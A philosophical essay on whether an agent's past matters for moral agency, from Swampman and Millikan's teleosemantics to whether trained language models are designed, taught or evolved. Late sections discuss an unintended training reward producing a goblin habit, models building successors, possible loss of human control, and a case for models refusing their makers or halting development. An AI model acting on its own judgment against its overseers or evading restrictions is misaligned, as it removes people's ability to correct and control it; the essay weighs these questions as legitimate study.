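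In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014, first published in 1996) gives two arguments that an agent's past matters in itself. One is about what a science of the mind can cover. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog, because frogs copy their genes from earlier frogs and selection weeds out most harmful changes. Humans are alike for similar reasons. Swampman resembles Davidson, and therefore other humans, only by coincidence. Human psychology therefore doesn't cover Swampman, and nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly. Millikan concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so does not think at all.

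Her other argument is that present dispositions cannot determine what a thought is about. Suppose Swampman sees Elise in the garden, takes her for her sister, Davidson's wife, and never finds out. We want to say that he had a false thought about the wife. If what he thinks about depends on what triggers the thought, this encounter suggests he was thinking about Elise. If it also depends on what could trigger the thought, we have to decide which possibilities count. For example, a stranger in Australia who looks just like the wife would fool him if she moved to California. We might count only what would happen in normal conditions, but Millikan asks what is normal for someone who has no past and belongs to no species. For an ordinary person, training helps settle which conditions are normal. Millikan learned to tell beeches from elms in reasonable light, so her mistakes in the dark do not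 change what she means by "beech".

### Replies to Millikan

Many people cannot believe that Swampman has no thoughts. Fred Dretske, who also thinks that content depends on history, tried to weaken this reaction with an example. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a replica of his old Tercel, but the needle of its "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. Dretske thinks that the gauge is not broken, because nobody designed it to measure anything. He suggests that people who are tempted to call it broken make the same mistake as people who attribute thoughts to Swampman.

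Dretske may be right about the gauge, but the gauge doesn't affect what the car does. Swampman's inner states, by contrast, guide him to the child, and he would turn left if the current carried her left. If he did this once, it would be a strange coincidence, but he would keep doing it for as long as he lived.

Consciousness makes Millikan's conclusion harder to accept. If experience depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman is horrified when he sees the child go under. It then seems to him that something terrible is happening, and this already looks like a thought about the world. Dretske avoids this result by denying that Swampman is conscious, which is hard to believe. A defender of the theory could instead say that things seem a certain way to Swampman but that how they seem is neither true nor false, which concedes much of what the critic wanted.

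Another reply bases content on present function. In 1976 Christopher Boorse imagined a population of rabbits that came into existence by accident, and claimed that their parts would still have functions. On this view, such a rabbit's heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood keeps the rabbit alive now. A brain state that makes the rabbit run from foxes has the function of detecting foxes, and is in error if a sheep triggers it. Millikan objects that without a history, functions depend on an observer's interests, so if Swampman's brain makes good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking. A defender can answer that making soup doesn't help keep Swampman alive or contribute to anything else he does.

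Survival is still a poor basis for the content of moral thoughts. Swampman risks drowning when he wades in, so the state that sends him into the water may not help to keep him alive. A better version would base the content on the state's role in his reasoning. The state leads him to look for a branch, call for help and check that the child is breathing, and it stops when he sees that she is safe. He can also correct himself, since he would stop the rescue and feel foolish if the "child" turned out to be a doll. This gives him a standard for his own mistakes that doesn't depend on his ancestors. It does not cover every mistake, since he may never learn about Elise, but a moral agent need not have perfectly definite thoughts about everyone he sees.

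The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* defends a version of teleosemantics that does not depend on actual history. The writer would accept that Swampman's thoughts have meaning, because we can still explain them well as optimised to match the world, much as we explain a chess grandmaster's moves by the desire to win. One could object that nothing did optimise them, but if the explanation works equally well without that history, it is hard to see why the history should be essential.

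Millikan's theory also has trouble with moral thoughts that do have a history. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures, the kimu, some of which acquire a mutation that makes them respond to red and enjoy it. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the red of the rising sun, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the kimu's inner state represents the absence of snorf rather than red. Pietroski points out that the kimu would gladly approach a red flag even if someone planted it among the snorf.

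Something similar could have happened with compassion. Suppose concern for injured strangers spread among our ancestors only because helpers gained a good reputation, whether or not the stranger needed help. The theory might then imply that the state that moves a woman to help an injured man represents a chance to improve her reputation. This would be a poor description of her if she helped just as readily when nobody could find out. Millikan could reply that the woman's own learning gave her thoughts about injuries different content. That may be true, but then the history of selection contributes less than it first seemed to.

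### Two laboratories

Millikan and others reply that intuitions about imaginary creatures like these are irrelevant. Water is H₂O, and an imaginary liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different chemistry would not be water, whatever people called it. Science may likewise discover that thoughts are states with a certain kind of history.

Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, agrees that we cannot simply assume that Swampman thinks. He uses Swampman to find out what scientific explanations depend on. He imagines one neuroscience laboratory studying Davidson and another studying Swampman, with neither team knowing which of them it has. Both teams explain how their subject remembers things and finds his way around by describing how his brain represents his surroundings. Richmond thinks their models would be equally good at predicting behaviour and equally useful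 in medicine. If so, explanations of this kind do not depend on the subject's evolutionary history.

A supporter of Millikan could say that cognitive science explains successful behaviour, and that nothing counts as success without a history. Richmond replies that scientists can explain how someone reliably gets from one place to another without calling it a success in the evolutionary sense. He also cites Louise Antony's similar point about biology, that a cancer specialist would be as interested in treating a patient from a swamp as one from Dallas.

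Richmond's argument covers only explanations of present abilities, and he allows that history matters to other questions, such as why our brains evolved as they did. But moral agency is also about present abilities. If the second team could give the same kind of explanation for why Swampman saved the child as the first could give for why Davidson would have, Swampman has at least something very like a reason.

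Millikan notes that when people first heard of unconscious thoughts, some objected that the idea was a contradiction. She answers that if something is like thought in every other way that matters to us, nothing prevents us from calling it thought. A critic can say the same about Swampman. Millikan would reply that history does matter, because a science of the mind needs it. Even if she is right, what matters for classifying minds may not matter for judging conduct. If Swampman killed someone, the victim's family would still have a complaint against him, whatever scientific category he belonged to.

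### Whether the duplicate soon acquires a history

Swampman lacks a past only at first. After a week in Davidson's house, he has met Davidson's friends and can recognise them when they visit again. This seems to answer Davidson's objection that Swampman had never encountered anything. On Davidson's view, then, Swampman might lack thoughts on Monday and have many by Friday, although he behaved in much the same way throughout.

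*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* suggests a compromise that might shorten the wait. It holds that content depends on structures that are still present for the kind of causal reason that gives them a function. This could apply to Swampman's survival. If noticing deep water keeps him from drowning in his first minute, the brain structures responsible are still there partly because of what they did, so they now have a history, though a very short one.

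Millikan's own view is stricter. She thinks that evolution determines how a person's later experience gives thoughts their content, and Swampman's brain contains nothing that evolved for learning. So it is doubtful that experience alone could ever give his thoughts content. If it couldn't, Swampman could live for fifty years, raise children and apologise to them when he lost his temper, without ever having a moral thought. If it could, an agent would need only a little experience, which any machine could get after someone switched it on.

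Most artificial agents are unlike Swampman because they do not arise by chance. Even Dretske would agree that a real car's fuel gauge has a function, since engineers put it there to measure fuel. A program copied from another program also resembles a minuteling more than it does Swampman, because the copy's structure results from what happened to the original. So Millikan's account excludes the product of the power surge, but not machines in general.

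### Having no history and having a bad one

The claim that a moral agent must have a certain kind of past is different from the claim that certain events in an agent's past can excuse what it does. Someone could reject everything Millikan says about Swampman and still think that brainwashing removes responsibility. An instant agent has no past, so no earlier brainwashing could excuse what it does.

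Mele makes this distinction by comparing positive and negative conditions. A positive condition requires an agent to have a history of some kind, and in Mele's sense it always implies that nobody can be responsible for the first thing they ever do. A negative condition only requires the absence of a bad history. Mele defends a negative condition, on which a person is not responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

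1. For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The person was responsible for having those values.
3. Manipulators, without the person's consent, recently reversed those values and made the action attractive.
4. As a result, the person either cannot bring themselves to do otherwise, or can do so only because of values the manipulators supplied.

This excuses Sally, the gentle woman who woke up with a killer's values, but not Athena, who never had earlier values for anyone to reverse.

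John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a positive condition. They think responsible agents must see themselves as agents whose choices have effects, and as fair targets of attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. Agents must also have formed these beliefs in an appropriate way from evidence, which seems to include the results of their own past actions. Athena could start with these beliefs, but she could not have formed them this way.

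Mele doubts that it matters how someone came to believe they can fairly be praised or blamed. He imagines Phil, a kind man who has long believed, for philosophical reasons, that nobody is a fair target of praise or blame. One night, surgeons implant the opposite belief. The next morning Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does on Saturdays, and now thinks he deserves some credit. Few of us would deny him that credit because of where the belief came from.

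Suppose lightning produces an exact duplicate of Sally just after the psychologists have finished with her, and the two women commit identical murders. If we separate the two claims, Mele's condition excuses Sally but not the duplicate, even though they are alike in every present respect. Frankfurt would blame both, because he thinks that how people came to be as they are is irrelevant. Many people will want to excuse both, perhaps because the duplicate never had a chance to become anyone else.

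There is some reason to treat the two women differently. The psychologists destroyed the character Sally had developed, and the murder conflicts with that character, whereas the duplicate never had a different one. But we would also feel uneasy about punishing someone who had existed for only an afternoon. If that unease is justified, the reason may be that responsible agents need time to examine their values. That would be a positive condition after all, but a modest one, which a machine could meet without having evolved or having had a teacher.

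### History as evidence

Even if an agent's past does not matter in itself, it can be evidence of what the agent is like now. Suppose a museum robot bumps into a visitor and says, "I'm sorry, are you hurt?" We cannot tell from the apology alone whether the robot would say the same thing to a pillar. If we know that its engineers connected a recording to the bumper, we can expect that it would. If it learned to apologise by finding out which collisions injured people, it may not.

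We can be right to draw different conclusions about two robots that behave in exactly the same way if their histories differ. Suppose robots that understand why injuries are bad pass a behavioural test 90 per cent of the time, and robots that merely imitate pass it 60 per cent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a robot understands by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If half the robots with one kind of history understand, a pass raises the probability that such a robot understands from 50 to 60 per cent. If only one in a hundred with another kind of history understands, a pass raises it from 1 to about 1.5 per cent.

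We have a good idea of how often human upbringing produces moral understanding, because billions of children have grown up and we know how most of them turned out. But nobody has established how often any method of building machines produces it. A machine's history is therefore most useful for ruling out apparent evidence of moral understanding. It can show that a robot's apology is a recording, or that the robot had seen the test questions before.

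We can't predict how Swampman will behave from his origins. But if we knew that he was physically identical to Davidson, we could predict, without knowing where he came from, that he would save the child. We wanted to know his history to learn about his present state, and a good enough description of that state would do instead.

### Looking inside

No outward test can give such a description, so researchers would have to study how the machine reaches its decisions. Richmond describes two methods from brain research that could serve as models. One is to remove or disable a part and see which abilities survive. People with damage to a region at the side and back of the brain may be unable to recognise objects but still reach for and grasp them normally, which suggests that the region is involved in recognition but not grasping. The other is to remove features of the surroundings. A frog will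 starve among motionless insects but leap at a dangling piece of meat, so its hunting depends on movement, not on whether the object is an insect.

Suppose a care robot stops combing a resident's hair when she winces, and researchers find an internal state that is usually active when she is in pain. This might be only a detector for a certain facial expression. They could check in several ways:

- They suppress the state. If it matters to the decision, the robot should go on combing.
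- They replace the wince with other signs of pain, such as a swollen wrist. A detector for facial expressions would not respond.
- They give the robot a different kind of decision, such as whether to report a colleague who handles residents roughly. The same state should influence it.
- They tell the robot that the resident needs a splinter removed. It should carry on gently despite the pain, because it has a better reason to continue than to stop.

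Good results would be much stronger evidence than an apology. If 90 per cent of robots that understand and 1 per cent of imitators produced them, they would multiply the odds that a robot understands by 90. For the robot with the unpromising history, the probability would rise from the 1.5 per cent it had reached after the test of behaviour to about 58 per cent. A second, independent result of the same strength would take it above 99 per cent. Evidence of this kind could therefore outweigh almost anything we knew about where the robot came from.

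Such experiments can mislead. A brain may compensate for a missing part, or have another part that does the same job. Richmond also describes a study in which people still saw depth after the researchers had removed the cues that require two eyes, because the images accidentally contained cues that one eye could use. A care robot might likewise stop combing because of another signal that nobody had noticed. In one respect, programs are easier to study than brains, because researchers can run many identical copies, change one thing in each and prevent them from learning in the meantime.

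Millikan could object that these experiments reveal only the causes and effects of the robot's inner state, and would not show that the state is about pain unless it also had the right history. But in a real robot, such a state would exist because engineers had chosen it or training had preserved it, so it would have some kind of history. We might then disagree about whether that history gave the state the right content. We would have to decide whether a robot that recognises pain in unfamiliar forms and treats it as a reason to stop is still missing something because its makers only wanted to avoid complaints.

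## What each view says about a trained language model

Unlike Swampman, a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude has a history, and its developers know a good deal about it. They start with a language model whose billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, are random. Training changes these numbers until the model can write a sermon or explain a tax return.

Gudmunsen thinks every artificial system is designed, including the most complex products of machine learning. Developers decide how the system can learn, what counts as success and which examples it sees, and they do this to give it a function, which can be as broad as answering people's questions. The system was still designed for that function if people use it for something else, just as Ozempic was designed to treat diabetes even if most people now take it to lose weight.

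The model is also taught, because it learns from human writing and then from ratings and written principles. It can be both designed and taught, just as a breeder can both design her dogs and train them. It is less clear whether the model has evolved.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

In the first stage of training, the model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat", and the model gave "mat" a probability of only 10 per cent. The training program works out, for every parameter, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have made "mat" more likely. It then moves all the parameters a little in the helpful direction and goes on to the next example. This is gradient descent. For a single parameter w and a measure of error L, each step is

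new w = old w − η × (slope of L at old w),

where η sets the size of the step. If L is (w − 3)², the best value of w is 3. Starting from 1, the slope is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, so with η at 0.1 the parameter moves to 1.4. The next slope is −3.2, which takes it to 1.72, and it keeps approaching 3.

Natural selection could also bring w to 3. If creatures have w values of 0.8, 1 and 1.2, and those closer to 3 leave more offspring, the average will rise in the next generation. When variations are small and equally spread in every direction, the average of a large population moves roughly down the same slope that gradient descent follows.

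The two processes work differently, however. Moths differ from one another before any bird arrives, and new differences appear whether or not they would help. Gradient descent changes one model, and the program calculates which change would help before making it, so no worse variants have to exist or die. A company may run a million copies of the finished model, but they don't form an evolving population, because they all have the same parameters and the success of one copy does not produce more copies like it.

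Training doesn't involve inheritance in the ordinary sense either, because each step overwrites the old parameters and leaves the same model, slightly changed. Similarly, a woman who learns a skill in a piano lesson doesn't inherit it from her earlier self.

The later training stage, which uses preference ratings, looks more like selection because the model's answers vary and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. But one learner produces all the answers, so the process is more like Menace learning through its beads than a population of moths evolving.

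Selection does happen between models. Developers train several versions, release the best, and may train the next model on its answers, which can pass on its habits. But people decide which version is best, whereas nobody chose what would help our ancestors survive. Gudmunsen considers this the important difference from natural selection, so on this view a language model fails the requirement that moral agents must have evolved.

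### Playfulness and goblins

Developers do not choose everything a model learns. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company rewarded a playful style to train "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Without anyone noticing, the reward also tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent.

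An analysis from the time of GPT-5.4, a later model, found that Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest. Reusing the model's own answers in later training probably helped the habit spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too.

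So OpenAI deliberately trained the model to be playful, but it neither intended nor foresaw the goblins. Gudmunsen claims that designers are the causal source of what existing artificial systems do, including systems made by ordinary machine learning. His claim probably also covers systems made by methods called evolutionary, because he thinks the result has a more stable connection with the designer's actions than with the evolutionary process. As with the golf ball for the moon, he expects designers to adjust a system until it serves their purpose.

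This is convincing for playfulness. Suppose a company wants a playful model, and its first attempt at training succeeds 70 per cent of the time. When it fails, testers fix the problem 90 per cent of the time. The released model is then playful with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. If the company does not care about playfulness, suppose the probability is 0.1. The company's choice therefore changes the probability by 0.87. The result of the first attempt changes it by only 0.1, because testers fix most failures.

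Suppose that training produces a goblin habit 30 per cent of the time when the company rewards playfulness and 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The company's choice then makes a difference of 0.25 to whether the released model has the habit. How training turned out makes a difference of 1, because nobody tests for the habit and whatever training produces goes straight into the released model.

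| Behaviour | Difference made by the company's choice | Difference made by how training turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Playfulness, which testers check | 0.87 | 0.1 |
| Goblins, which nobody checks | 0.25 | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but the two behaviours do differ in this way. When OpenAI found out why GPT-5.1 kept mentioning goblins, it removed the reward responsible and filtered creature words out of the training data. If the model had not mentioned goblins, OpenAI would not have adjusted the training to make it do so. Gudmunsen's argument that designers would compensate for different conditions therefore doesn't apply to this behaviour.

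He could reply that the example describes the company's action too broadly. OpenAI applied one particular reward, not just any reward for playfulness, and it scored answers with goblins or gremlins above answers without them in 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company examined. The connection between that exact reward and the goblins may be very strong. Since Gudmunsen thinks intentions are irrelevant, OpenAI could be the causal source of a habit it had never thought of.

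But this reply makes it too easy to be a causal source. A father who hums the same tune every morning may not know that his daughter has picked it up. If we describe his action as humming exactly that tune, it may be very strongly connected to her humming, and parents would then be the source of many of their children's habits. Without a rule about how finely to describe the cause, the causal-source test does not settle who is the source of the goblins.

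Even if OpenAI was not the source, the model was not responsible for mentioning goblins. Agentless Sources only specifies when another agent's influence rules out responsibility. To be responsible, the model would also need to be able to respond to reasons for and against mentioning goblins, and a verbal tic is poor evidence that it could. Gudmunsen's general verdict could also still hold despite a few exceptions, because he thinks an agent lacks responsibility in general if other agents are the source of enough of its actions. To apply this test to a model, we would need to know how much of its behaviour its developers aim at and check, which nobody has measured. The unchecked part could be large, because people ask chatbots about so many things.

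The source of a habit can also change after the habit is discovered. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it traced the problem, so it added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to reduce mentions of goblins. It also published a command that removes the instruction. If a user runs that command and the model then mentions a goblin, there is a good case that the user is the source.

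### Programs that evolve

Gradient descent does not work directly on ordinary computer code, because code can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. AlphaEvolve, which found a new way to multiply matrices, uses variation and selection instead. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and that the user typically provides the evaluator that scores them. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go back into the database, and the system is designed to keep them varied as well as good.

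Unlike gradient descent, this process maintains many variants at once, some of which leave modified copies of themselves. The mutations are less blind than in nature, since a language model generates them and can select changes that look promising. But the programs have evolved at least as much as dogs have under breeders. The language model itself does not evolve by generating these changes, just as a breeder does not evolve by breeding dogs.

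A program for multiplying matrices is not a moral agent, but somebody might use the same method to look for one. Gudmunsen would say that the user who wrote the evaluator was still the causal source of what the program did. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Like the testers in the playfulness example, they corrected the process until it gave them what they wanted.

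However, the experts did not know which program they would get. Their aim is stably connected to the program's speed and correctness, while the search determines how it works. As in the case of the mob boss and the hitman, the two measures of causal strength give different results. Gudmunsen is probably right about what an evolved program is for, but that does not make its user the source of every detail.

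The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves programs that write code, including their own. It is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the newer system tests each change instead. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the system repeatedly chooses parents from an archive of coding agents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system adds some new agents to the archive and discards the rest. Because the archive keeps many agents, not only the current best, the search can follow several lines of descent at once.

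These agents can rewrite themselves, but their independence is limited because they cannot change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that goes further by basing its search on how promising whole family lines are. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two others, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

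Even that would not be enough to remove a designer's influence. Schmidhuber's original machine would rewrite its code only after proving that the change increased its expected utility, which is its expected score on a goal that somebody gave it. After a thousand rewrites, it could still be pursuing that goal. Whether a machine can come to reject its original goal for good reasons matters more than how much of its code it can rewrite.

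### Models that help build their successors

Language models now do much of the work of developing new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

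Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A strong model trained by a weak supervisor does less well than one trained on correct answers, and the aim was to close that gap. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of it in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

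Claude's judgement about what to try next is harder to assess. In one test, a Claude model compared other Claude models' suggestions with what human researchers had done. It rated the best model's suggestion higher 64 per cent of the time, but Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. In separate cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

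In May 2026, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time on the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A Claude model judged which attempts succeeded.

None of these figures shows that Claude is the causal source of the next Claude's values. Claude could write all the code for its successor without choosing what the successor values. If Anthropic's staff had wanted a blunter model, Claude would presumably have written the code for that instead. Anthropic says that people still supply the goals and that Claude is much weaker at choosing them.

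This might change. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that each version of Claude could one day come from the version before it "without human involvement". Agentless Sources would apply to such a successor just as it does to one designed by humans, because the condition concerns the actions of any other agent, whether or not that agent is human or responsible. That seems right, because otherwise a company could make a responsible robot simply by having a non-responsible robot build it.

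The influence of the original engineers might still fade. Suppose each version makes a difference of 0.9 to the next one's values and has no other way to affect later versions. After ten steps, the first version's influence is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The engineers who made the first version have at most that much influence on the last version, compared with 0.9 for the version just before it, so they are probably not the source of its values.

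If so, there may be nobody in the chain to hold responsible for a particular harm, because each version gets its values from an earlier one and the engineers' influence is too weak. We could still blame the engineers for starting the process without a way to stop it, as we would blame someone who lit a fire in a dry forest, whatever path the fire took.

Johnson would say that the last version is still an indirect product of human decisions. Frankfurt would look only at what that version is like now. Fischer allows that a designed agent's values can be its own from the start, and this seems to hold whether the designer was a person or a program.

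### Independence and safety

When testers correct a model, they make their company more clearly the causal source of what it does. If Agentless Sources is right, they also make the model less likely to be responsible, although we want them to keep correcting it. Designers do not intervene in Gudmunsen's simulated worlds, so the agents there might be responsible but not friendly.

One argument for keeping control is Anthropic's warning that the rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. Another is that blaming an independent machine after a disaster would do little for the victims.

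There is also a case for independence. Engineers cannot foresee every situation, and a model that only does what they have checked may do badly in a new one. A model that understood why patients need care could help someone its developers had never thought about. It could also refuse a harmful order from its makers. Anthropic suggests that future models might be wise enough to halt development if they could not make it safe.

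People would need good evidence that a model was wise before relying on its wisdom, and the tests of moral understanding so far don't provide it. Developers who give up control now would be taking a serious risk, and doing so might not produce a responsible agent.

The conflict is also limited in scope. For Frankfurt and Fischer, engineers can give a new machine good values without making it any less responsible. Even someone who accepts Agentless Sources can distinguish shaping what an agent wants from limiting what it can do. A bank that requires two signatures on large payments restricts its clerks, but a clerk who steals a small sum is still responsible for the theft. Developers could similarly restrict which files a model can open without deciding what it does with the files it can open. But a model that wanted to do harm might find a way around the restrictions, so good values would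 still matter.

### Comparing the verdicts

Whether a trained language model meets Floridi's criteria depends on the level of abstraction. A released model's parameters normally stay fixed, like the boxes whose beads never change. But the model's replies depend on what came earlier in the conversation, so a correction at the start may change its later answers. The model looks adaptive to an observer who follows the conversation, but not to one who also reads the code and parameters.

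On Millikan's theory, a model's training might give its inner states the wrong content. Suppose a state is active whenever a user describes being in pain, and training preserved it because it helped the model predict text or earn good ratings. Given that history, the theory might imply that the state represents likely words or popular replies, and not that anyone is hurt. As with the kimu, this might poorly describe what the state now does.

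In the table, a verdict depends on facts if people who accept the view could settle the verdict by studying the model or its training, and on philosophy if the main dispute is about whether the view is right or how to interpret it.

| View | Verdict on a present-day language model | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability are enough | An agent, if we follow whole conversations | Philosophy: whether such a weak standard is enough for moral agency |
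| Semler: a moral agent needs mental states and moral competence | Not a moral agent in January 2025; unsettled for newer models | Mostly facts about what newer models can do |
| Hakli and Mäkelä: design rules out responsibility | Not responsible | Philosophy |
| Gudmunsen: no other agent may be the causal source | Probably fails for behaviour that developers aim at and check; may pass for the rest | Both: how much developers check, and how finely to describe their actions |
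| Frankfurt: only present capacities matter | Could be responsible despite its design | Facts about its capacities |
| Moral agents must have evolved | Fails | Philosophy: the facts about gradient descent are clear |
| Moral agents must copy themselves | Normally fails, since companies make the copies | Philosophy: better copying would not improve its moral capacities |
| Moral agents must maintain themselves | Fails, since people keep its computers running | Both: whether moral agents need feelings, and whether feelings need a self-maintaining body |
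| Moral agents must create | Passes for original work; unproven for new moral situations | Facts, once we agree on what kind of creativity matters |
| Moral agents must learn from humans | Passes if learning from human text and ratings is enough | Both: whether it understands or only imitates, and whether it must be able to answer to people |
| Agents can learn morality from other machines | No clear evidence, since it has already learned from humans | Facts |
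| Millikan: thoughts need the right history | Has a history, but perhaps the wrong one for moral thoughts | Philosophy |
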